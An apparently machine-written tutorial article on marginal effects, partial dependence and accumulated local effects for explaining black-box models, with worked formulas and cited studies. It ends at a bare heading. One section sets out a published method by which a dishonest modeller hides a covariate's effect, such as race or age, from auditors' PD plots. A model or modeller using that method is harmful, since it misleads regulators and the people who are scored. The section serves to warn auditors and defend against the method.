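# Marginal effects as explanations of black-box machine-learning models

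## What a covariate effect means in a regression model

A marginal effect is the change in a model's prediction when one input variable, or covariate, changes and the others stay fixed. Economists, political scientists and epidemiologists use marginal effects to interpret regression models, which relate an outcome such as income or illness to a set of covariates. Calculating a marginal effect requires only the model's predictions, so it also works for black-box models, where a reader cannot tell from the fitted parameters how the prediction depends on a covariate. The usual examples are random forests, boosted tree ensembles and neural networks.

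Researchers adopt black-box models for their predictive accuracy, but then miss being able to read from a simple regression how much age or price matters and in which direction. Marginal effects are a possible substitute. They are easy to compute, but a single average may hide effects that differ from person to person, and changing one covariate alone may produce a case unlike any in the data. Alternatively, researchers can use an interpretable-by-design model, such as a linear regression, and read the effects directly from it.

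### The coefficient of a linear regression

A linear regression predicts with a weighted sum. Let x be the covariate of interest and let z stand for all the others. The prediction is

f(x, z) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z

and the weights b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients. Now add 1 to x, leave z alone, and subtract the old prediction from the new one:

f(x + 1, z) − f(x, z) = b₁

Everything else cancels in the subtraction, including the starting value of x and the value of z, so one number describes the effect for every observation.

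In *Marginalia*, a plain-language guide to marginal effects, Heiss (2022) regresses penguins' body mass on flipper length and gets a coefficient of about 50 grams per millimetre. The model predicts about 50 grams more for a flipper of 181 mm than for one of 180 mm, and the same increase from 220 mm to 221 mm. Heiss likens a numeric covariate to a slider and a categorical one to a switch. In a second model, with species as the only covariate, the coefficient for Gentoo penguins is nearly 1.4 kg, the difference between their predicted mass and that of Adélie penguins, the baseline species.

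The coefficient on flipper length describes how the model's predictions differ between two penguins that differ only in flipper length. The other covariates are held fixed in the calculation, not by an experiment that changed any penguin's flippers, so the coefficient has this meaning even if no such pair of penguins exists.

Whether a single coefficient gives a covariate's effect depends on the formula the analyst chose. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Marginal Effects* give the example f(x, z) = b₀ + b₁x² + b₂z² + b₃xz. Its slope in x is 2b₁x + b₃z, which depends on both covariates, so no coefficient alone is the effect of x.

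### Logistic regression already breaks the rule

For yes-or-no outcomes the standard model is logistic regression. It computes the same weighted sum as before, η = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z, and then converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−η))

The coefficient b₁ still has a constant meaning, but only on the scale of η, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). With b₁ = 1, a unit step in x multiplies everybody's odds by 2.72. Few people think in log-odds, though, and on the probability scale the constancy is gone. The slope of p with respect to x is b₁p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.50 and shrinks towards zero at both ends. With a coefficient of 1:

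| Starting probability | Slope at that point | Probability after a unit step in x | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.125 | +0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.731 | +0.231 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.981 | +0.031 |

The same coefficient yields a change of 23 percentage points for one person and 3 for another. The slope can also differ from the change produced by a full unit step. The slopes at probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 are identical, but a unit step adds more than twice as much probability from 0.05 as from 0.95, because the curve is getting steeper at the first point and flatter at the second.

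The effect of x also depends on the other covariates, z, even though the formula contains no product of x and z. These covariates shift η, which determines a person's position on the curve, so the effect of x will generally differ between two people with the same x and different z.

### Five ways to report an effect

When the effect varies, an analyst must decide what kind of change to measure and for whom. The table uses the notation above, with h for the step size, n for the number of observations, bars for sample means, and a and b for values the analyst picks. The practical questions are about a model that predicts a patient's risk of disease from body weight x and other characteristics z.

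| Quantity | Formula | Practical question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative effect | ∂f/∂x at (x, z) | How steeply does predicted risk rise with weight for this patient? |
| Forward difference | f(x + h, z) − f(x, z) | How much higher is predicted risk if this patient weighs 5 kg more? |
| Average marginal effect (AME) | (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)], or (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f/∂x at (xᵢ, zᵢ) | How much does predicted risk change on average across these patients? |
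| Effect at the means | f(x̄ + h, z̄) − f(x̄, z̄), or ∂f/∂x at (x̄, z̄) | How much does it change for a patient who is average in every respect? |
| Effect at representative values | f(a + h, b) − f(a, b), or ∂f/∂x at (a, b) | How much does it change for, say, a 60-year-old smoker of 90 kg? |

The derivative effect is the limit of the forward difference divided by h as h shrinks to zero. It is a rate, but readers tend to treat it as the change in the prediction from a one-unit step. In the logistic example, a slope of 0.0475 suggests a gain of about 5 percentage points, but the true gain is 7.5. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, prefer forward differences partly for this reason. A categorical covariate cannot change by a small amount, so the analyst compares the predictions for two categories.

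The AME and the effect at the means have similar names but can differ widely. In the logistic example, two people who differ only in x might have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Each has a slope of 0.0475, so the AME is also 0.0475. At their average x, the probability is 0.50 and the slope is 0.250. The effect at the means is therefore about five times the AME, and it describes a person who is not in the data.

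Marginal effects computed from the same model and data can also differ in real applications. The textbook chapter *Slopes*, written around the marginaleffects software package, fits a logistic regression to 2,825 participants in an HIV-testing study. The model predicts whether a participant went to a test centre to learn the result from the distance to the centre and whether the participant received a financial incentive. For someone with an incentive who lives one unit of distance away, the slope of the probability with respect to distance is −0.069. At the means of the covariates it is −0.024, and the average marginal effect (AME) is −0.052. The 95% confidence interval for the effect at the means, −0.051 to 0.003, includes zero, but the interval for the AME, −0.070 to −0.034, does not. An analyst who reported only the effect at the means might have concluded that the evidence for an effect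 of distance was weak.

An effect is therefore incomplete unless the analyst states where it was evaluated. This is easy to get wrong because, as LOST's *Marginal Effects in Nonlinear Regression* warns, some software commands return the AME by default and others return the effect at the means. The page treats the AME as the usual choice unless a particular representative case is of interest.

The word "marginal" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. In economics it means "additional", as in marginal cost, and refers to a small change, expressed mathematically as a derivative. In probability theory, to marginalise is to average over the distribution of some variables, so a "marginal" estimate averages out individual differences. An average marginal effect is marginal in both senses. Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects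 for R and Python*, use "marginal effect" only for slopes and call a difference between two predictions a "comparison". Scholbeck and colleagues use "marginal effect" for both, which is more convenient for black-box models because some have no useful slopes.

### Models without coefficients

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, usually hundreds. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the covariates, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres or whether it is within a kilometre of a station. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, and the tree's prediction for every case that reaches the leaf is the average outcome of the training observations there. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the data, with a random selection of covariates available at each test.

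A boosted tree ensemble also combines many trees, but its prediction is a starting value plus a small contribution from each tree. The algorithm grows the trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

The parameters of both models are thresholds and leaf values. A covariate may appear in thousands of tests, and each test affects only the cases that reach it, so no single parameter gives the covariate's effect. The prediction is also a step function of the covariate. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the prediction changes only if the covariate moves far enough to cross a threshold.

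A neural network's weights look like regression coefficients but can't be read as covariate effects. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and the results become inputs to the next layer. Suppose a network has a single unit, and its prediction is x + z − 1 when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The weight on x is 1, but the effect of a small change in x is 1 when x + z exceeds 1 and zero when x + z is less than 1. In a large network, the effect of one covariate passes through many units at once, and the values of all the covariates together determine which of those units respond.

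An analyst can still change an input and compute the prediction again, even if the model has no coefficient for that input. The textbook chapter *Machine learning* does this with boosted trees that predict the rental prices of more than 50,000 Airbnb properties in London. It adds two bedrooms to every property, keeps the other covariates as they are, and finds that the predicted price rises by £23.3 on average, which is an AME with h = 2.

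### Model, population and causal effects

The £23.3 is certainly a fact about the fitted model, but a landlord thinking of building an extension, or an economist studying London rents, would want it to describe actual rents.

An example from *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) helps separate the possibilities. A hotel chain wants to estimate how full its competitors are. Their prices are public but their occupancy is not, so the chain obtains data on both and trains a model to predict occupancy from price, local events and the weather. Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so the model predicts higher occupancy where prices are higher.

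Suppose an analyst raises the price in the model's input by 5% and leaves events and weather unchanged. The change in predicted occupancy is the model effect, f(x + h, z) − f(x, z). Anyone with access to the model can compute this effect exactly, and it describes the model correctly even if the model is bad.

The population effect replaces the fitted model with the true conditional mean, μ(x, z), which is the average occupancy of all hotels with price x and circumstances z. The effect is μ(x + h, z) − μ(x, z), the average difference in occupancy when hotels charge 5% more under the same recorded conditions. The model effect estimates this quantity, possibly poorly if the data are few or the algorithm has smoothed away part of the pattern. Athey points out that machine-learning methods are designed to predict accurately on new data, not explicitly to recover μ so that one covariate can be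 varied at a time.

Then the chain considers raising all its prices by 5%. The causal effect is the expected change in occupancy, E[Y(x + h) − Y(x) | x, z], where Y(x) is the occupancy a hotel would have if its management set the price at x. This effect is presumably negative, even though price and occupancy are positively associated. The association is positive because high demand raises both, and the recorded covariates only partly capture demand.

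More data and a better-fitting model can bring the model effect closer to the population effect, but neither narrows the gap between the population effect and the causal effect, even with infinite data of the same kind. Good predictive accuracy doesn't show that this second gap is small. As Athey notes, a model with the correct causal effect of price would predict occupancy worse on ordinary hotel data, where high prices and full hotels go together. To learn the causal effect, the chain needs a randomised pricing experiment, a source of price changes unrelated to demand (such as an input cost), or a defensible assumption that the recorded covariates include everything that affects both price and occupancy.

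The right effect to use depends on who needs it. An auditor checking whether a credit-scoring model treats applicants differently by ethnicity needs the model effect, which requires no causal assumption about the outside world. A social scientist describing how rents vary with size needs the population effect. The hotel manager needs the causal effect and would lose money by acting on either of the others.

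## Effect curves for any predictor, and what correlated covariates do to them

Two extra bedrooms add £23.3 to the predicted price of a London Airbnb, on average across properties of every size. That average doesn't show whether a second bedroom adds more than a sixth bedroom does. Black-box models can fit almost any shape of relationship, so analysts often draw a curve of the prediction against the covariate instead.

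The common choices are individual curves (ICE), partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE). All three need only a dataset and a way to compute predictions. PD and ALE curves have the same shape if the covariate of interest is independent of the others, or if its effect in the model doesn't depend on their values (no interaction). When correlation and interaction occur together, the two curves can look very different.

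### Individual curves and partial dependence

As before, x is the covariate of interest and z stands for all the others. An individual curve traces one observation's prediction as x varies:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, zᵢ)

The abbreviation stands for "individual conditional expectation". To draw the curve for observation i:

1. Choose a grid of values for x, such as 50 quantiles of its observed values.
2. Copy the observation once for each grid value, put that value in place of x, and leave zᵢ alone.
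3. Compute the prediction for each copy and join the points.

These curves show all the marginal effects from the previous section. The forward difference for observation i is the change in its curve from xᵢ to xᵢ + h, and the derivative effect is the slope of the curve at xᵢ.

A plot of several thousand individual curves is hard to read. PD, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is their average:

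PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, zᵢ)

1. Pick a grid value v.
2. Set x to v in every row of the dataset and leave the other columns as they are.
3. Compute the n predictions and average them.
4. Repeat for the rest of the grid and plot the averages.

A flat PD curve can mean either that x has no effect or that rising and falling individual curves cancel out, so it is safer to also plot at least some of the individual curves it averages.

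### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed ALE for datasets with correlated covariates. The method averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves, and at each value of x it uses only observations that are already close to that value:

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(qₖ, zᵢ) − f(qₖ₋₁, zᵢ)] − c

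The outer sum runs over intervals of x, from the leftmost to the one that contains the value being plotted. The inner sum runs over the nₖ observations whose own x lies in interval k, between the edges qₖ₋₁ and qₖ. In steps:

1. Cut the range of x into K intervals, usually at quantiles so that each holds about the same number of observations.
2. For each observation in an interval, compute the prediction with x at the upper edge and again with x at the lower edge, leaving zᵢ alone, and subtract.
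3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant c so that the curve averages zero over the data.

With plenty of data and narrow intervals, the slope of the ALE curve at x approaches the average derivative among observations with X = x, or E[∂f/∂x | X = x]. The curve's height has no meaning by itself, so only changes along the curve matter.

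The analyst has to choose the number of intervals, K. More intervals give finer detail but leave fewer observations in each, which makes the curve noisier. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction framework, uses 20 quantile intervals for each continuous covariate in a survival model. ALE takes 2n predictions whatever the value of K, while PD takes one prediction per observation per grid value. Apley and Zhu compare the two in the slides *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, using a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington from 17,393 hours of data. With K = 500, a PD curve took about 25 seconds and an ALE curve took less than one second.

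### A check against the linear model

A curve meant to generalise the regression coefficient should return that coefficient when the model is a linear regression without interactions, such as f(x, z) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z.

- The individual curve for observation i is (b₀ + b₂zᵢ) + b₁x. The curves are parallel lines with slope b₁.
- PD is (b₀ + b₂z̄) + b₁x, which also has slope b₁.
- For ALE, the difference across interval k is b₁(qₖ − qₖ₋₁) for every observation in it. The differences add up to b₁ times the distance from the left end of the range, so the slope is again b₁.

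None of this depends on the correlation between x and z. The same argument works for any additive model f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z), where all three methods recover g up to a constant.

A more obvious method is to average the predictions for observations with x near a given value, and repeat this along the range of x. Apley calls the result a marginal plot, or M plot. It fails the check when x and z are correlated, because the average z changes along with x, and the slope becomes b₁ plus b₂ times the slope of z on x. With b₁ = b₂ = 1 and two standard normal covariates correlated at 0.9, the M plot has a slope of 1.9 instead of 1. Regressing the outcome on x alone produces the same error, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias.

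Shapley values, another popular way to explain black-box models, come from cooperative game theory. A covariate's Shapley value is usually its share of the difference between one observation's prediction and the average prediction, so it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the covariate did. The formula in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) amounts to revealing the observation's covariate values one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes when a given covariate's value becomes known, and averaging over all possible orders. In the penguin regression with flipper length as its only covariate, the Shapley value is about 50 grams times the number of millimetres by which a penguin's flipper exceeds the average. A penguin with an average flipper therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, even though one more millimetre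 would still raise its predicted mass by about 50 grams.

### One function, two curves

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, use a test function that is simple enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂

Both covariates are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose this is the fitted model and an analyst wants the effect of x₁.

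To compute PD(x₁), we hold x₁ fixed and average the prediction over all values of x₂. The interaction disappears because the average of x₂ is 0, and the average of x₂² is 1, so PD(x₁) = x₁ + 1/2. The same calculation for x₂ gives PD(x₂) = x₂²/2.

ALE for x₁ starts from the slope in x₁, which is 1 + x₂. Among observations with a given x₁, x₂ averages 0.9x₁, so the slope averages 1 + 0.9x₁. Integrating this average slope gives ALE(x₁) = x₁ + 0.45x₁², up to a constant. The slope in x₂ is x₂ + x₁, which averages 1.9x₂ among observations with a given x₂, so ALE(x₂) = 0.95x₂², again up to a constant.

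The table follows x₁ across its range, with both curves shifted to pass through zero at x₁ = 0.

| x₁ | Average x₂ at this x₁ | PD | Slope of PD | ALE | Slope of ALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −1.8 | −2.00 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −0.9 | −1.00 | 1.0 | −0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 3.80 | 2.8 |

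The PD and ALE curves for x₁ both describe the same model correctly, but they have different shapes. In the PD curve, the prediction rises with x₁ at a constant rate, while in the ALE curve it falls until x₁ reaches about −1.1 and then rises more and more steeply.

The PD and ALE curves differ because they average over different groups. The PD curve at x₁ = −2 is the average prediction if every observation in the dataset had x₁ = −2 and kept its own x₂. The slope of the ALE curve at x₁ = −2 uses only the observations with x₁ near −2. Their x₂ is around −1.8, and for them a small increase in x₁ lowers the prediction. ALE suits an analyst who wants to know how a small change in x₁ would affect the cases found at each point of its range. PD suits an analyst who wants to compare settings of x₁ for one fixed population, and this comparison has a causal interpretation under further assumptions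 about confounding.

Apley and Zhu recommend reading an ALE curve locally, one interval at a time, and warn against reading it as what would happen if x moved across its whole range while the other covariates stayed fixed. In this model, every individual curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1 + x₂. The ALE curve bends because observations at the right end of the range have larger values of x₂ than those at the left end. It rises by 3.8 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, but an observation with x₂ = 0 would gain 2 and an observation with x₂ = 1.8 would gain 5.6.

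Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers the bend in the ALE curve a defect. The paper uses a linear model with an interaction, f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where x₁ has a mean of 10 and x₂ a mean of 50. The PD curve for x₂ has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. The ALE curve has that slope everywhere only if the covariates are uncorrelated. At a correlation of −0.9, its slope falls from 0.86 at x₂ = 40 to 0.14 at x₂ = 60, and at +0.9 it rises from 0.14 to 0.86. Grömping finds it counter-intuitive that the plotted effect of x₂ should depend on how x₂ varies with x₁, and argues that ALE repeats the M plot's mistake with slopes instead of predictions, which leaves PD as the only conceptually sound method of the three.

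Apley had anticipated the objection with the function f = x₁x₂. Its PD curves are flat at zero, although the prediction depends on both covariates. The ALE curve for x₁ is a parabola. Apley prints it as ρ(x₁² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, but the paper's definition gives half of that, which agrees with Grömping's formula and the 0.45 above. With a strong positive correlation, increasing x₁ tends to raise the prediction where x₁ is positive and lower it where x₁ is negative, and Apley suggests the parabola may be more revealing than a flat line. Apley also calls the debate largely academic, because nobody should interpret a single-covariate curve on its own when the interaction is this strong.

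Grömping seems right that PD is closer to what most people mean by the effect of one covariate with the others held fixed. But this assumes that the model predicts well at every combination of covariate values PD uses. The formulas above meet that assumption because they are exact everywhere, but a fitted model may not.

### The average marginal effect and the slope of PD

Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning*, say in passing that the average partial effect, their name for the derivative version of the AME, equals the average slope of the PD curve. This is true for the function above. Its slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂, which averages 1 over the data, and the PD curve also has slope 1.

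For f = x₁²x₂/2 with the same covariates, the slope in x₁ is x₁x₂. The AME is the average of this slope over the data, which is 0.9 because x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The PD curve for x₁ is x₁²/2 times the average of x₂, which is zero, so the curve is flat and its average slope is 0.

The gap comes from the pairs of values that enter each average. Write s(x, z) for the slope ∂f/∂x. Then:

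AME = (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ, zᵢ)

average slope of PD = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(xᵢ, zⱼ)

The AME combines each observation's x with its own z, whereas the average slope of PD combines every x in the dataset with every z. In the example, x₁ and x₂ usually have the same sign, so x₁x₂ is mostly positive for real observations. When every x₁ is paired with every x₂, the positive and negative products cancel.

The two numbers agree if x is independent of z, because shuffling then makes no difference. They also agree, whatever the correlation, if the slope is a function of x plus a function of z. This means that the model has the form

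f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z) + x·c(z)

where g, h and c can be any functions (g has to be smooth enough to have a slope). Interactions are allowed as long as x enters them linearly. The term x₁x₂ meets this requirement and x₁²x₂/2 does not. If neither condition holds, the AME and the average slope of PD can agree only by coincidence.

Klyne and Shah's remark therefore holds only under one of these conditions, and they state neither. Their method is unaffected because it aims to estimate the average partial effect, which they define as the mean of the slope over the joint distribution of x and z.

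ALE matches the AME without either condition. The slope of the ALE curve at each x is the average of s among observations with that x, so averaging the slope over the observed values of x gives the AME, apart from small errors from the interval width. Averaging over an evenly spaced grid instead would give too much weight to the sparse ends of the range. For f = x₁²x₂/2, the ALE curve is 0.3x₁³. Its slope is 0.9x₁², which averages 0.9.

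Forward differences behave in the same way, with the change over a step of h in place of the slope, so the conditions carry over to tree ensembles. A yes-or-no covariate is a special case. An analyst who compares the two categories for every observation computes

(1/n) Σᵢ [f(1, zᵢ) − f(0, zᵢ)]

which is exactly PD(1) − PD(0), with no condition on correlation or interaction. As a result, any weakness of PD is also a weakness of the AME for covariates such as sex, or membership of a particular ethnic group.

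### Predictions where there are no data

In the example with a correlation of 0.9, observations with x₁ = 2 have values of x₂ around 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. To compute PD at x₁ = 2, the analyst combines that value with every x₂ in the dataset. About half of those x₂ values are below zero, which is more than four of these standard deviations below 1.8. Only an enormous dataset would contain even one such case. Computing PD for correlated covariates nearly always involves extrapolation, which is prediction at combinations of values that the training data do not contain.

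Some of the combinations of covariate values are impossible, such as Grömping's example of a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall, and predictions for them are meaningless. Others are plausible but missing from the data. Grömping considers these the more important problem because a reader may care about the predictions and the model may get them badly wrong. A linear regression applies the same formula where there are no data as it does elsewhere, so its predictions there are reasonable if the formula is roughly right, but random forests and neural networks lack this safeguard.

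Apley uses a single decision tree to show how correlated covariates can distort a PD curve. The dataset has 200 observations scattered closely around the diagonal x₂ = x₁, with both covariates between about 0 and 1, and the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂². The point x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.9 is far from the diagonal, and its true value is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. A version of the tree cut down to eight leaves predicts 1.62 there, because the only training observations in that leaf come from the top end of the diagonal, where x₁ is also large. The full 100-leaf tree has the same weakness. Its PD curve for x₁ is much too high at small values of x₁, while its ALE curve stays close to the true straight line.

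The true function in this example has no interaction, so its PD and ALE curves are identical. The fitted tree's curves differ because its errors in the empty corners act like an interaction.

Standard accuracy checks do not reveal the problem. Apley repeated the exercise with neural networks and a little noise in the outcome, generating 50 datasets and fitting a new network to each. Cross-validated R² ranged from 0.965 to 0.975 across the datasets. The noise limits even a perfect model to about 0.972, so the networks were about as accurate as they could be. All 50 ALE curves for each covariate were close to the truth, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

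Grömping compared two random forests trained on 2,000 observations from the linear model with an interaction, again with a correlation of −0.9. The forests differed in how many covariates the algorithm could choose from at each test, one or two. Both had an R² of 95.3% on the training data, only slightly below the 96.2% of a correctly specified linear regression. Grömping then computed the mean squared error over a grid that included the empty corners:

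| Model | R² on the training data | Mean squared error over the whole grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct linear regression | 96.2% | 0.04 |
| Linear regression without the interaction | 94.4% | 29 |
| Random forest, two covariates available | 95.3% | 133 |
| Random forest, one covariate available | 95.3% | 336 |

The PD curve for x₂ in the worst forest was almost flat, although the true PD curve rises by 0.5 per unit. The ALE curve's slope was close to the true slope in the middle of the range but not towards the ends, where observations were scarce.

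The flat curve correctly shows the model effect, but it is a poor guide to the population effect. Even as a description of the model, it depends mostly on predictions the forest would never have to make in use.

### Hiding an effect in the empty regions

A dishonest modeller can exploit the fact that two models can agree on all the real data and disagree elsewhere. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) showed that a model can depend heavily on a covariate and still have a flat PD plot for it. Many of their examples come from insurance, where this matters in practice because, under guidance for US state regulators, companies that set rates with tree-based models are expected to supply plots of the relationship between each covariate and the outcome.

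Their altered model first uses a classifier to judge whether an input looks like a real case or an artificial combination of covariate values. It returns the original prediction for inputs that look real and a substitute value for the rest. The modeller chooses the substitute values so that the average prediction over all the inputs behind a PD plot reaches whatever level they want. Real customers get nearly the same predictions as before, but the plot changes completely. Earlier work by Baniecki and colleagues manipulated PD plots by tampering with the data used to draw them. Xin and colleagues leave the data alone, so an auditor who inspects the dataset will find nothing wrong with it.

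They tested the method in three settings:

- The insurance data cover about 100,000 French motor policies, and the original model is a boosted tree ensemble that predicts the number of claims from 14 covariates. Driver's age has a correlation of 0.92 with the covariate that records driving-licence age. After the attack, the PD plots for driver's age and for vehicle value were both close to flat.
- The COMPAS data describe 5,855 offenders screened in Florida in 2013 and 2014, and the original model is a neural network that predicts reoffending. Its PD plots showed lower predicted risk for older people and for people of Asian and Native American descent. The attack flattened the plots for age and race, although no covariate had a correlation with age above 0.58 in absolute value.
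- In simulated data, six covariates had correlations of only 0.3 with one another. The outcome depended equally on the first five and not at all on the sixth. The attack made the plot for the first covariate roughly flat and gave the irrelevant sixth one a rising line, while leaving 92% of predictions on held-out data unchanged.

The simulated case is the most worrying because a correlation of 0.3 is hardly visible in a scatter plot. With enough covariates, weak correlations together make most artificial combinations distinguishable from real ones.

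The attack fails if the covariate is independent of all the others, because then the artificial combinations look like real ones. A classifier that labels more inputs as artificial makes the plot easier to control, but it also mislabels more real cases and changes their predictions. Some substitute values may fall outside the possible range, for instance below zero for a probability. Xin and colleagues also assume that the regulator can't read the code, which would presumably reveal the two-part construction.

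Plotting individual curves offers some protection against this attack. For the COMPAS model, Xin and colleagues found that the curves looked clearly abnormal after the attack, but only when they plotted all of them. The abnormality was much harder to see in a summary showing the 10th and 90th percentiles. They also think a more careful attacker could make the full set look less suspicious, and they advise against using PD plots to certify that a model doesn't discriminate. The same advice should apply to the AME of a yes-or-no covariate, which is the difference between two points on the PD plot. If an auditor switches every applicant from one ethnic group to another and finds no average change in the prediction, the attack could have produced that result.

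### What ALE and conditional methods repair

ALE moves each observation only to the edges of its own interval, so nearly all of the predictions it uses are close to real data. An attack that changes the model only in empty regions should therefore barely change the ALE curve. The AME has a similar advantage when the covariate is continuous and the step is small, but loses it as the step grows.

This protection depends on having enough data. Where observations are sparse, the intervals have to be wide, and moving an observation to the far edge of one may still put it in a region without data. Narrow intervals with few observations give noisy averages, and Heiß and colleagues found in simulations that small samples degrade ALE estimates more than PD estimates. ALE also requires a covariate whose values have an order, because it adds up differences from left to right. Race has no natural order,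 so ALE is poorly suited to the covariate that matters most in the COMPAS example. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel within an interval, because ALE still averages them there.

Methods that condition on the covariate avoid extrapolation more directly, but they mix in the effects of other covariates. The M plot is the simplest of these methods. Suppose the model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the M plot for x₂ is a line with a slope of 0.9. A regulator might want to know this because it shows how predictions differ between groups as they actually are. But the slope isn't an effect of x₂ in the model, and PD and ALE would both show no effect.

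Conditional Shapley values also credit a covariate with the effects of others correlated with it. The usual software computes Shapley values by combining covariate values from different observations, which involves extrapolation, as PD does. Conditional versions use only combinations that are plausible given the values already revealed. Zhu and Apley analyze a linear model with coefficient b₁ on x₁ and zero on x₂, measuring a covariate's importance as the average of its squared Shapley values. The conditional version gives x₁ an importance of (1 − 3ρ²/4)b₁² and x₂ an importance of ρ²b₁²/4. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.39b₁² and 0.20b₁², so x₂ gets about half as much importance as x₁ even though the model doesn't use it. The ordinary version gives the expected b₁² and 0, provided that the model extrapolates well.

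Grömping proposes stratifying the data by a correlated covariate, drawing a separate PD curve for each group, and stopping each curve where that group's data end. In a dataset of 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, and a PD curve for displacement includes predictions for combinations such as a very large engine with very little power. Grömping divided the cars into five horsepower groups. A random forest's predicted fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. Stratifying removes most of the extrapolation and keeps the interaction visible, but it becomes impractical when x is correlated with many covariates, because the groups soon contain too few observations.

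## What an average effect hides: interactions and nonlinearity

An average effect can mislead even when the covariates are independent and every prediction is made close to real data. Suppose a fitted model is f(x, z) = x·z, where z is +1 for half the observations and −1 for the other half, independently of x. Raising x by one unit raises the prediction by 1 if z is +1 and lowers it by 1 if z is −1. These effects average to zero, so the AME is 0 and the partial dependence (PD) curve for x is flat. A model that does not use x has the same AME and the same flat curve.

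Other common summaries don't distinguish the two models. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is also flat, because z averages zero at every value of x, and the effect at the means is zero too. The simplest way to tell the models apart is to report the standard deviation of the individual effects next to their average. This standard deviation is 1 for x·z and 0 for the model that ignores x.

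Fitted models show the same pattern. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 500 simulated observations. The outcome rose by 3 per unit of x₁ when another covariate, x₃, was positive, and fell by 3 otherwise. The network predicted new data well (R² = 0.94), but its PD curve for x₁ was nearly horizontal. The individual curves showed that the effects differed, but such curves don't identify the covariate responsible.

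Scholbeck and colleagues found almost complete cancellation in real data. They trained a support vector machine, another kind of black-box model, to predict tasters' ratings of 4,898 Portuguese white wines. The AME of raising a wine's pH by 0.3 was about zero. But the average effect was +0.12 rating points for wines with at most 11.4% alcohol and −0.39 for stronger wines. These effects cancel if about three-quarters of the wines are in the weaker group.

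A curved effect can average to zero without any interaction. If f = x² and the values of x are spread evenly around zero, the positive and negative values of the slope 2x cancel, so the average slope is zero. The PD curve still shows the nonlinearity, because it is the parabola itself. Drawing a curve therefore shows nonlinearity in one covariate, but not interactions.

### Real steps instead of slopes

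For f = x², the AME also depends on which kind of marginal effect the analyst averages. The slopes average 0, but a step of 1 changes the prediction by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, and these forward differences average 1.

As in the logistic example, the slope differs from the change over a full unit step. For x², the difference is exactly 1, wherever the step begins. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer the forward difference because it is always a change that the model predicts.

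The argument is stronger for tree ensembles, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere. Their forward differences are also zero for observations that cross no threshold, and the share of such observations is worth reporting.

Forward differences can also measure the effect of changing several covariates at once. In the wine data, Scholbeck and colleagues raised pH by 0.3, alcohol by one percentage point and potassium sulphate by 0.5 grams per cubic decimetre. No ordinary plot can show a prediction over three covariates, but the combined change still has a single effect for each wine. These effects formed several separate clusters, and their average was again negligible.

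The main drawback is that the analyst has to choose the step. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend one that is meaningful in context. For example, a 1 kg difference in body weight may be too small to matter to a patient's health, while 5 kg might be worth acting on. Without such knowledge, an analyst can use one unit of the covariate as recorded, or one standard deviation. Two analysts who choose different steps will report different effects for the same model, and both will be correct.

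A large step can also move observations outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, with an outcome of x² plus noise. With a step of 1, every observation above 4 ends up outside that range. A forest predicts the same value everywhere beyond its last threshold, so at x = 5 it predicts almost no change, although the true change is 11. The analyst can shorten the step, but in tree-based models a shorter step crosses fewer thresholds. The analyst can also leave out the observations that would end up outside the range, but this changes the population that the average describes.

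### Measuring how straight the step is

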